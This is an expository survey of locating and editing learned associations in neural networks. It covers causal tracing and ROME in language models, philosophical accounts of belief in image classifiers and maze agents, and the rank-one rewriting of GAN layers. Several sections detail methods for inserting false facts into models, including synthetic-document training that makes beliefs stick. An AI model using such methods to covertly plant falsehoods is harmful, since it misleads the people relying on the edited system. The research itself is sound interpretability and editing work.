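# Locating and Editing Beliefs in Neural Networks Other Than Language Models

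## How facts are located and edited in language models

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing one thing a neural network has learned without retraining the whole network. Researchers have developed it mainly on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, where the edit usually changes a fact, such as which city a tower is in. The best-known family of methods, called locate-then-edit, finds the part of the network that holds the fact and then changes only that part.

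Neural networks that classify images, generate images or play games also learn things that are wrong or go out of date. For example, a classifier may have learned to treat wheels as a sign of a car, which causes errors when something else has wheels. Whether locate-then-edit can help depends on what it requires of a network, and those requirements are easiest to see in language models.

### Networks, weights and activations

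A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it and passes the result on. The network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they determine what it computes on every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Editing the weights therefore makes a lasting change, whereas editing activations affects only a single run.

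Networks differ in how their layers combine information. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each layer mixes only neighbouring points. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step, carrying a running summary forward. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which instead uses attention, an operation that lets each position in a sequence draw on other positions. A feed-forward layer follows each attention operation. It is a small two-stage network that processes each position separately. Most language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. In GPT-type models, each token draws only on the tokens before it.

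Transformers can also produce outputs other than text. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into square patches, fed the patches to a transformer as if they were words, and trained it to classify the images. The last layer of such a network, called the classification head, turns internal features into a score for each class.

### Locating a fact

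*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most later work follows. It represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model should continue with "Seattle". To do this, the network must retrieve the city's name from the tower's name at some point, and causal tracing is a procedure for finding where. It runs the network on the same prompt under three conditions.

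1. In the clean run the network processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors that stand for "Space Needle" before the first layer sees them. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run they corrupt the subject again, but set one activation, at one layer and one token, back to its clean value. The rest of the calculation then continues without interference.

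The measure of interest is how much of the right answer comes back, which Meng and colleagues call the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle) with one activation restored − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

Repeating the third run for every layer and every token shows where the model carries the fact. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

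They also found strong effects in the final layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the network produces its answer there. The effect at the end of the subject's name was new. At that point the network has processed only "The Space Needle" and has not reached the relation. Restoring the feed-forward layers' contribution at this early site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers held the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer had any effect. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not remove the effect in this way. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network receive a representation of the subject and output remembered properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

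### Changing a fact

If that account is right, a small change in one of those layers should be enough to make the model output Paris as the location of the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test this. ROME treats the second stage of a feed-forward layer as a memory in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is its value.

ROME first finds the key for the Space Needle by running the model on texts that end in the tower's name after various random openings, and averaging the vectors that enter the memory at the last token of the name. It then searches numerically for the new value, a vector that makes "Paris" the probable answer when substituted for the layer's output. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. Only after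 finding both vectors does ROME alter the layer's weights, using a short formula that makes the old key return the new value and disturbs the layer's other pairs as little as possible. The idea of inserting a pair in this way came from a 2020 paper by Bau and others on an image-generating network.

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit of this kind as having an address with two parts, a layer and a token. Meng and colleagues tried many addresses and got the best results at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where the trace had identified. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the locations that tracing identifies and those where editing works.

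### Judging an edit

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions of success. Reliability means the edit works on the given case: the model now completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". Generalisation means the edit carries over to related cases, first of all to rewordings such as "Which city is home to the Space Needle?" Locality means the edit leaves unrelated cases alone, so the model still places the Statue of Liberty in New York.

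How well a test detects damage to unrelated facts depends heavily on which facts it checks. One common test draws them at random from a wide range. Meng and colleagues found that every editing method scored between 23 and 25 per cent on it, about the same as the unedited model, so the test could hardly detect damage. They therefore built a harder one, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert. Its locality check uses close neighbours, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is true (here, other sights in Seattle). The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned the wanted answer a higher probability than its rival. The wanted answer is the new one in the first two columns and the old one in the third.

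| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact, either changes neighbouring facts too or fails to carry over to reworded prompts. ROME avoids both problems. The scoring is lenient, though, because it compares only two possible answers and does not require the model to produce the right one.

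Updating what follows from an edited fact is harder. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, had already proposed testing for this. For example, a model edited to treat "A viper is a vertebrate" as true should also treat "A viper has a brain" as true. ROME does poorly on some such tests. Its edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Paris" and "The iconic landmark in Paris is the Space Needle" require two separate edits.

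### Language-model editing in 2025 and 2026

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods that score about 96 per cent in the usual evaluations. Those evaluations supplied the earlier words of the correct answer while the model produced the later ones, and cut the output off at the correct length. When an edited Llama 2 model had to answer questions without this help, the average score fell to 38.5 per cent.

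Edits also interfere with one another as they accumulate. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested MEMIT, a successor of ROME that inserts many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, which confines each change to directions that spare existing memories. Both methods broke down after about 2,000 successive edits. Solving for 10,000 edits jointly still worked, and Liu and colleagues derived a rule for making edits one at a time that produces the same weights as the joint solution, apart from rounding errors. Gupta and colleagues reached 10,000 successive edits with a different method. They noticed that the edited weight matrices keep growing, to more than ten times their original size under MEMIT, until the edited layers outweigh the rest of the network. They preserved the model's general abilities by limiting that growth and ending the search for each new value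 earlier.

Researchers still disagree about how deep an edit goes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared AlphaEdit with further training on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. Training on the documents often produced a belief that the model applied in related tasks and defended when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly on nearly every test. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found better results for editing. They edited recent chat models and then asked them questions that require the new fact plus one further step. With ROME, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, up from 6.4 before the edit, and most answers earned either full marks or none. Both findings can be right, because this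 test was easier than the one Slocum and colleagues used. It involved single facts instead of elaborate false stories and did not challenge the model's answers.

Plain fine-tuning has recovered some of its reputation. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) show that it becomes a leading method if researchers choose well which weights to tune and make repeated passes through all the edits in small batches, instead of finishing each edit before starting the next.

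### What the recipe assumes

Locate-then-edit rests on five assumptions, some of them shaky even for text.

1. The content fits into a sentence. ROME starts from a subject, a relation and an object, and Meng and colleagues state that they had not looked at logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.
2. Some part of the input names the subject. Without a name there is nothing obvious to corrupt in a trace, and no last token from which to take a key. The name is also a blunt handle. Ye and colleagues asked models edited with MEMIT about some other property of the same subject, and in 70 to 75 per cent of cases the models still preferred the inserted answer to the correct one.
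3. The association sits in few places, and researchers can find them. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the 2022 pattern, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more than feed-forward layers. One of their checks disagreed until they replaced it with a stronger intervention, so the exact location is less certain than the fact that it varies. Spreading an edit over several layers brings its own trouble: Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, found that the share MEMIT assigns to the earliest of its chosen layers contributes almost nothing.
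4. A layer works as a memory that can take in a new pair without losing the old ones. Yao and colleagues found that ROME worked on one large model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and failed on another, OPT-13B, because the formula inverts a matrix that in OPT-13B has no inverse.
5. Someone can check the result by asking in other words. Rewordings are what separate a changed fact from a changed reflex to one prompt.

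Two separate changes call these assumptions into question. The first is a change of architecture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that has no attention. Mamba's input and output are still text, so a fact can still be stated in a sentence, its subject named and its wording changed. Only where the fact is stored and how the memory works are in doubt.

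The second change is in the network's output. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' vision transformer has the same attention and feed-forward layers as a language model, and so perhaps the same kind of memory. But its input is a grid of patches in which no token marks the end of a name, and its output is a list of class scores, so nobody can ask it the same question in different words. A convolutional image classifier differs from GPT-2 in both its layers and its output, so when an edit fails there, either difference could be the cause.

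## What could count as a belief in a network that does not use language

After a successful edit, a language model completes a sentence differently, and people naturally describe this as a change in what the model believes. Other networks do not complete sentences. For example, an image classifier may have learned to raise its score for "car" when it detects wheels, and an agent may have learned to reach a goal in a maze, receiving a picture of the maze at every step and outputting a move (up, down, left or right). Whether either network has beliefs depends on the account of belief one adopts, and the main accounts treat the two networks quite differently.

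### Dennett's thermostat

The most permissive account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that even a thermostat has beliefs. Hase and colleagues adopted this account for language models. On this view, a belief is an informational state that is separate from any motivational state. A thermostat has a simple form of each, since it registers the room's temperature and has a target temperature. Turning the dial changes the target but not the reading, and the two together determine whether the boiler runs.

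Hase and colleagues add some properties that make a state more belief-like, drawn from Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. Beliefs should combine with various motives and with one another, and should have some internal structure. A believer should respond to new information, sort new beliefs into categories and be roughly consistent. These properties come in degrees, and Hase and colleagues warn that too strict a standard would exclude many beliefs that people earnestly express.

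The maze agent could have the required separation. One pattern of activations might register where the goal is, while something else in the network drives the agent towards it. Watching the agent cannot settle this, because an agent that heads for the top right corner may have registered a goal there or may go to that corner whatever is in it. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes the same difficulty with animals, noting that observers can work out what an animal wants only if they know what it thinks, and vice versa. The classifier was trained for a single task and has no goal that can be varied, so nothing shows its information about wheels combining with different motives, unless researchers replace the classification head with one that does another job, such as counting vehicles.

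In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs but says they have little content. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about heat only because someone has connected it to a boiler. He then imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition gives the internal states more to do and leaves fewer other jobs the device could perform. By this measure, the classifier is firmly connected to the world only at its input. Its layers respond to wheels of many kinds and would be useless for controlling a water tank, but its output is a numbered list, and people supply the word "car". The maze agent is connected to the maze at both input and output, because its moves change the next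 picture it sees.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set stricter conditions for belief. They look inside language models for a representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model then uses to determine its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. What the probe finds is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

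Accuracy requires that the readings be mostly right on questions where the network ought to be right. If the readings are degrees of belief, they should do well under a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for reporting one's real probabilities. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help to explain why a network succeeds. The standard can be applied without sentences, and is easier to apply that way. Anyone who generates mazes knows where the goal is in each one, whereas a test set of sentences has to leave out most of economics and philosophy. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that had scored over 80 per cent on plain factual statements and added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.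 A maze probe could fail in the same way if the goal had always been in the top right corner, because a probe that detected the corner would appear to detect the goal.

Coherence has two parts. The first, consistency, requires that a sentence and its negation not both be read as true, that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and that sentences with the same meaning get the same reading, as with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The second, which Herrmann and Levinstein call richness, requires the same measurement to work on logical combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Much of consistency still applies without language. If a maze has one goal, a probe's probabilities for all the squares should add up to one, and mirroring the picture should move the reading to the mirrored square. Richness mostly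 does not carry over, because no single picture shows only that the goal is either in the left half or next to a wall. A researcher can combine the readings of two probes, but then the researcher is doing the logic rather than the network.

Uniformity means the same representation, read in the same way, works across subjects, so a probe built on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. Language models may not meet this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction marking truth in a model's activations can differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. For a network with only one subject, the nearest equivalent is a more modest requirement that a probe trained on small mazes should work on large ones, or that a probe for wheels should work on lorries as well as cars.

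The last standard, use, requires the network to rely on the representation as a belief when it determines its output. Researchers test this by changing the representation. If they shift a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this hard to test in general because nobody knows the overall algorithm a language model follows, and they contrast it with the simpler case of board positions in Othello. The maze agent resembles the Othello case because, if researchers move the goal in its internal representation, they know which way it should now turn.

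The use standard is therefore easier to test in networks that do not use language, and the coherence standard is harder to test. A shorter list of standards may suit these networks better. Herrmann and Levinstein compare theirs with three that Harding proposed in 2023 for representations of grammatical properties, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property. A classifier's activations for "wheel" can meet all three. For example, they can misrepresent a round table as a wheel and raise the score for "car".

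### Inferring a belief from decisions

Another approach defines belief by behaviour alone, so it does not require language. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) counts an agent as believing something if it acts as though it had observed that the thing is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the thing is false. For example, an attacker that wants to fight only weak opponents holds back when a weak defender stands its ground, because it cannot see the weakness. It would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak, so under this definition it falsely believes that the defender is strong. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that behaviour cannot identify a belief when the agent would act the same way in either case. A maze agent's movement down a corridor with no turnings, for instance, does not show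 where it believes the goal is.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the behavioural idea into a statistical test. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Every case contained one unknown yes-or-no fact. For each case they used 16 separate prompts, three to ask in various forms how likely the fact was and thirteen to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, often with stated betting odds or penalties for error.

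The test assumes that one number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. This number is the inferred degree of belief. For a decision prompt j, the assumed relation is

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z, with β_j greater than 0

where α_j and β_j are constants that Smolin and Wilder estimate for that prompt. Keeping β_j positive means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction of this kind the test would be empty, since a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour at all. They then estimated z for new cases from some of the responses and predicted the others. For the most capable models the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons between cases in the right order and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Weaker models did much worse. Replacing z with two numbers did not detectably improve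 the predictions, which is some evidence that one degree of belief is enough.

The method depends on asking many questions about the same case, but a classifier accepts only the image. The maze agent allows a partial substitute, because researchers can start it from many squares of the same maze and test whether a single estimate of where it takes the goal to be predicts its move from each. But if the picture shows the whole maze, this estimate may be unnecessary. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models agents with complete knowledge and faultless perception, whose beliefs are always identical to the actual state of their surroundings. An observer who can see the maze could predict such an agent's moves without mentioning belief. The test would be informative if the agent made mistakes or could not see everything.

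A decision-based test exists for networks that output only labels. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, modelled 200 convolutional classifiers as economic agents. In the model, each agent chooses how closely to look at an image, forms probabilities for the ten possible classes and picks the label with the highest expected value. The test checks whether some set of values and information costs would make every network's choices optimal, so that none would gain by switching labels or by adopting another network's way of looking. The classifiers passed by a wide margin. The probabilities in this model are beliefs in the economist's sense. However, the data record only how often each true class receives each label, so the test describes average behaviour and cannot show what a network believed about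 a particular image or a part of it, such as a car's wheels. The test also requires at least two networks, and many different sets of values fit the same choices equally well.

### Associations, situations and mere dispositions

These accounts also differ in the kind of state they identify. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes beliefs that a person holds even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgments that are active at a given moment. He suggests that a neural network's weights encode such beliefs and its activations encode such judgments.

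The classifier's link from wheels to "car" is a stored association because it is in the weights and applies to every photograph. The activations that register a wheel in the lower left of one photograph are a situation representation because they describe the current input. In the maze agent, a tendency to expect goals in the top right corner would be a stored association, and the location of the goal in the current maze would be a situation representation. An editor has to change the weights to remove the link between wheels and cars, but can make the agent head for a different square in one maze by changing only its activations.

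The behavioural definitions fit situation representations much better. An agent can observe that the goal is on the left, but a classifier cannot observe from any single photograph that wheels count towards cars. Smolin and Wilder's z is also specific to one case, although the weights help to determine it. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. The reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Runs with different reasoning still tended to agree somewhat, as one would expect given that they share the same weights.

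Stored associations also do badly on one of the properties that Hase and colleagues list, responsiveness to new information. Once training has ended, showing the network a thousand photographs of wheeled suitcases does not change its link between wheels and "car". In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) explains why good performance cannot reveal this limitation. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both then receive complete reports about the connections in a new environment. One system draws a new map while the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no question about the original map could have revealed. A finished classifier is like the system that keeps its old map, because its associations stay the same until someone else edits the weights.

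A stored association is also more than a disposition to output a label, since every classifier has such a disposition for every image, and so would a table of images and their labels. Saying that a network associates wheels with cars means that some shared part of it links the two across many images, and that altering this part would change its output on all of them. The output "car" is not enough to establish this, because the network may have relied on the road. A probe that detects wheels in the activations is not enough either. Wu distinguishes information that a researcher can recover from information that the system itself exploits, and establishing the second requires an intervention or other causal evidence.

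Information that a system uses may still not be a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a belief is a state that counts as defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining oneself as a head chef when one is not. They think that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because a false model of the world would meet the training objective if it predicted the text well. A language model might have beliefs if it also received images from a camera, or if its makers had chosen the training text for its truth. By this argument, the classifier has a stronger claim to beliefs than the maze agent, because its makers paired photographs with labels that were meant to be correct. The maze agent was rewarded for reaching the goal, and a false map that got it there would have earned the same reward.

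### Sentences, maps and degrees

Another question is what the content of such a belief would be. On a widely shared view, the content of a belief is a proposition, the kind of true or false claim that a sentence expresses. Starzak and Newen describe how this view divides philosophers who study animals. Some think that animals have a language of thought and can therefore have beliefs, while others conclude that animals have no beliefs because they have no language.

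Alternatively, beliefs can resemble maps. *Thinking with maps* discusses whether thought could occur in maps, which work differently from sentences. Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, points out that if a map has a symbol for mountains, it represents any place without the symbol as having no mountains. The sentence "Ben Nevis is a mountain" leaves open whether anything else is. This matters for editing because someone who writes the goal into a new square of a maze agent's map must also erase it from the old square, or the map will show two goals.

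Philosophers disagree about whether map-like states are beliefs. Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate probably differ in structure from conceptual states such as beliefs and desires. On their view, a map found inside the maze agent would not count as a belief. Chalmers prefers a broader category, the "generalized propositional attitude". He includes a mouse's map of its surroundings because the map can be accurate or inaccurate, and because its content can be specified as a spatial structure or as the set of possible worlds that fit it. He also includes the thermostat, and leaves aside whether any of these systems has a mind.

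For a network that works on a grid, a map and a list of propositions may not be very different formats for belief. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and others trained to play Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether there was a black piece on the square e4, and when the researchers changed the activations to represent a white piece instead, the network chose moves that suited that change. The activations as a whole represent a map of the board, but one can restate that map as a list of propositions, one for each square. Dennett gives a reason not to treat the sentence as the standard form of belief. He says that speaking forces people to be more definite than their convictions are, like a diner who has to say how many baked beans he wants.

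The classifier's association fits neither format well, because it is a matter of degree. In the simplest case, the classification head computes a score for each class by multiplying the strength of each internal feature by a weight and adding the results. In most classifiers, the log-odds of "car" against "truck" equal the difference between their scores. If the weight on the wheel feature is 0.7 higher for "car" than for "truck", a wheel feature of strength 1 roughly doubles the odds of "car" over "truck". The association is more like a measure of support than a statement that could be true or false, and that support can be too strong or too weak for the world in which the classifier operates.

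Without sentences, researchers also need another way to decide what a state is about. Chalmers finds two principles in most philosophical theories of mental content. The first is the information principle, on which a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, such as wheels in the image. The second is the use principle, on which a state's content depends on what it causes, such as a higher score for "car". Probing relies on the first principle, and causal tracing relies almost entirely on the second. Either principle can mislead on its own, so the evidence is best when a state both responds to wheels and changes the output as information about wheels should.

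### Whether the word adds anything

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still reject the word "belief", on the grounds that the classifier has a rule by which wheels raise the score for "car", and calling that rule a belief doesn't help us predict anything new. Dennett himself gives the example of a lectern in a lecture hall, which one could credit with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, which everybody already knew. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could also accept all of their results and deny that the results are evidence of belief.

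Some of this disagreement is only about the word "belief". Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thought that whether animals have beliefs depended on whether the concept properly applies to them, and that more facts about animals would not settle this. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker Gun and the Species of Belief*, distinguishes the beliefs people attribute to one another in everyday life from the cognitive states that scientists posit under the same name. A network could have states of the scientific kind without having beliefs in the everyday sense.

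The sceptic also argues that the weights and the input already determine every output, so a full calculation would make talk of beliefs unnecessary. Chalmers replies that people could hardly follow such a calculation, that it would not tell them why the system acted as it did, and that it would miss generalisations. Dennett illustrates the last point with Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for shares. Unless they also see him as someone with beliefs and desires, they will not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

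*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) turns this reply into a condition that talk of belief is legitimate only when it unites behaviours that would otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a simple link between one stimulus and one movement explains everything it does. If an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, its behaviour needs another kind of explanation, because the situations share only the fact that the animal can do something to get food, and the movements share only a tendency to succeed.

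The maze agent could meet Bennett's condition to some extent. It goes up from one square and left from another, and no single patch of the picture or direction of movement explains both moves, but each brings it closer to the goal. If one internal state represents the goal's location and guides all those moves, identifying that state lets researchers predict what the agent will do from squares where they have never placed it. The classifier's rule about wheels is more like the tentacles example. It would more plausibly count as a belief if the same information about wheels also affected the scores for "bus", "bicycle" and "wheelchair", and if a new classification head could use it to count vehicles. Bennett regards meeting the condition as a matter of degree, but thinks the thermostat does not meet it at all.

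## Rewriting one association in a layer of an image network

A classifier's link between wheels and "car" is a stored association, whether or not it counts as a belief. Researchers have been rewriting such associations since 2020, starting with image networks. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed one layer of an image generator so that it drew something different in a given context. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the method to classifiers. Meng and colleagues then adapted it to language models as ROME. Bau is an author of all three papers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, trace the idea of model editing back to the work on generators.

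### A layer as a memory

The generators in the 2020 paper are the image-producing halves of GANs (generative adversarial networks). A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, so one trained on photographs of churches can produce any number of new images of churches. It has a series of convolutional layers, and between layers the image is represented as a grid of vectors, each describing what will appear at its location.

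Bau and colleagues treat the weights of one layer as a memory. The key is the vector that enters the layer at a single grid point, and the value is the small patch of output that the layer produces from it. In their example, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 2,304, with 256 for each point in a three-by-three grid. The layer's calculation stays the same if its weights are arranged as a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and multiplying W by the key then gives the value.

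Describing the layer as a store of keys and values is useful because both have recognisable content. The same key matches places with similar content in many images, and a value rendered on its own produces a small piece of a recognisable object. A pair can therefore act as a rule, such as "at the top of a tower, draw a pointed roof".

Using a matrix as a memory is a much older idea than GANs. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) connects it to Kohonen's correlation matrix memories of 1972, in which the values were called "data". Retrieval is exact if all the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another. In that case W can be the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over all pairs, and multiplying W by one key returns that key's value, because every other term is zero. A matrix with 512 columns can hold up to 512 such pairs without error. A real network has far more keys, and they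 overlap, so W can only keep the total squared error small.

### The smallest change that stores a new pair

Suppose a user wants the layer to return a new value v∗ for the key k∗. Many matrices W′ satisfy W′k∗ = v∗. Bau and colleagues choose the one that leaves the smallest total squared error on the pairs already stored. If W fits those pairs as well as any matrix can, this amounts to minimising

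Σ |(W′ − W)kᵢ|²

which is the total squared change in the layer's output over all the stored keys kᵢ. For a purely linear layer the solution takes three steps.

1. Let C be the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the stored keys. This square matrix records how large the keys are in each direction and how much they overlap. Minimising the sum above subject to W′k∗ = v∗, with a Lagrange multiplier for the condition, gives (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found.
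2. If C has an inverse, multiplying both sides by it gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.
3. Putting this into the condition W′k∗ = v∗ gives Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The edited matrix is therefore

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The factor v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the desired output and the layer's current output. The factor C⁻¹k∗ determines which other inputs the edit affects. For any input k, the output changes by the gap multiplied by (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), so it stays the same if k∗ᵀC⁻¹k is zero. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix is called rank-one, which is where ROME gets its name.

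A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what C contributes. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let the stored keys be (1, 1) and k∗ = (1, 0). The edit should make the layer return v∗ = (0, 1) for k∗. Here C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so C⁻¹k∗ is (1, −1) and k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is 1. The gap v∗ − Wk∗ is (−1, 1), so the formula adds a matrix with the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A naive edit would use k∗ in place of C⁻¹k∗ and add a matrix with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

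| | Rows of the weight matrix | Output for k∗ = (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Edit with C | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Naive edit along k∗ | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Both edits store the new pair, but the naive one also sends (1, 1) to (0, 2), because (1, 1) overlaps with (1, 0). The edit with C avoids this by moving along (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). The naive edit is one full step of the delta rule, a classic learning rule that *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* describes as a way of updating this kind of memory.

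The other key's output stays unchanged only because two keys fit into two dimensions. If the layer also stores (0, 1), the formula gives the matrix with rows (0, ½) and (1, ½). The new pair is still exact, but (1, 1) now goes to (½, 1½) and (0, 1) goes to (½, ½). The total squared change for these two keys is 1, compared with 2 for the naive edit. In a real layer, where the stored keys far outnumber the dimensions, the formula minimizes the damage but cannot eliminate it. How the formula behaves when k∗ lies outside the range of the stored keys is a separate problem that matters for choosing where to edit.

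Layers in real networks are not purely linear. After multiplying by W, a typical block rescales the results and sets negative numbers to zero, so no formula gives Λ directly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k∗ from the linear case and search numerically for the Λ that brings the block's output closest to v∗. In the example with 512 inputs, the search adjusts 2,304 numbers, whereas the whole matrix has about 1.2 million. An edit that covers many grid points has several keys and can use several directions, which makes the change low-rank instead of rank-one. Meng and colleagues did not need the search because the key and value they used in a transformer are the input and output of a single matrix, with no non-linear step in between.

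### Edits to image generators

Users of the 2020 method specify an edit through a three-step interface, without handling vectors. Bau and colleagues illustrate the steps by putting hats on horses. The user first copies a riding helmet from one generated image, and the layer's output in that region becomes the value. The user then pastes the helmet onto a horse's head in another image, and the features entering the layer at that spot become the key. Finally, the user marks the heads of a few other horses, which the method uses to find a direction that represents horses' heads in general. After about eight seconds of computing, the generator draws hats on horses in many poses and settings, although its training photographs included no horse wearing a hat.

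In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau (2020) compares earlier work, which altered one image at a time, to changing the fields of one record in a database. The new work aimed to change the logic of the program.

To measure the effect, the researchers edited a church generator to replace domes with spires or, in a separate edit, with trees. They produced 10,000 images for each edit and used another network to label what each pixel showed. The table gives the percentage of dome pixels that became the new object and a standard measure of how different the rest of the image looks, where lower is better.

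| Method | Domes to spires | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank edit of one layer | 92.0 | 0.02 | 48.7 | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7 | 0.29 | 41.3 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2 | 0.36 | 10.2 | 0.31 |

Restricting the edit to one layer helps, and restricting its direction reduces the damage elsewhere by a factor of ten or more. An edit meant to make faces smile was less successful. A classifier labelled 78.4 per cent of the original faces as smiling, and the edit raised this to 84.4 per cent, slightly below the 85.8 per cent from fine-tuning. However, people comparing the two sets of faces for realism preferred the fine-tuned ones less than 9 per cent of the time.

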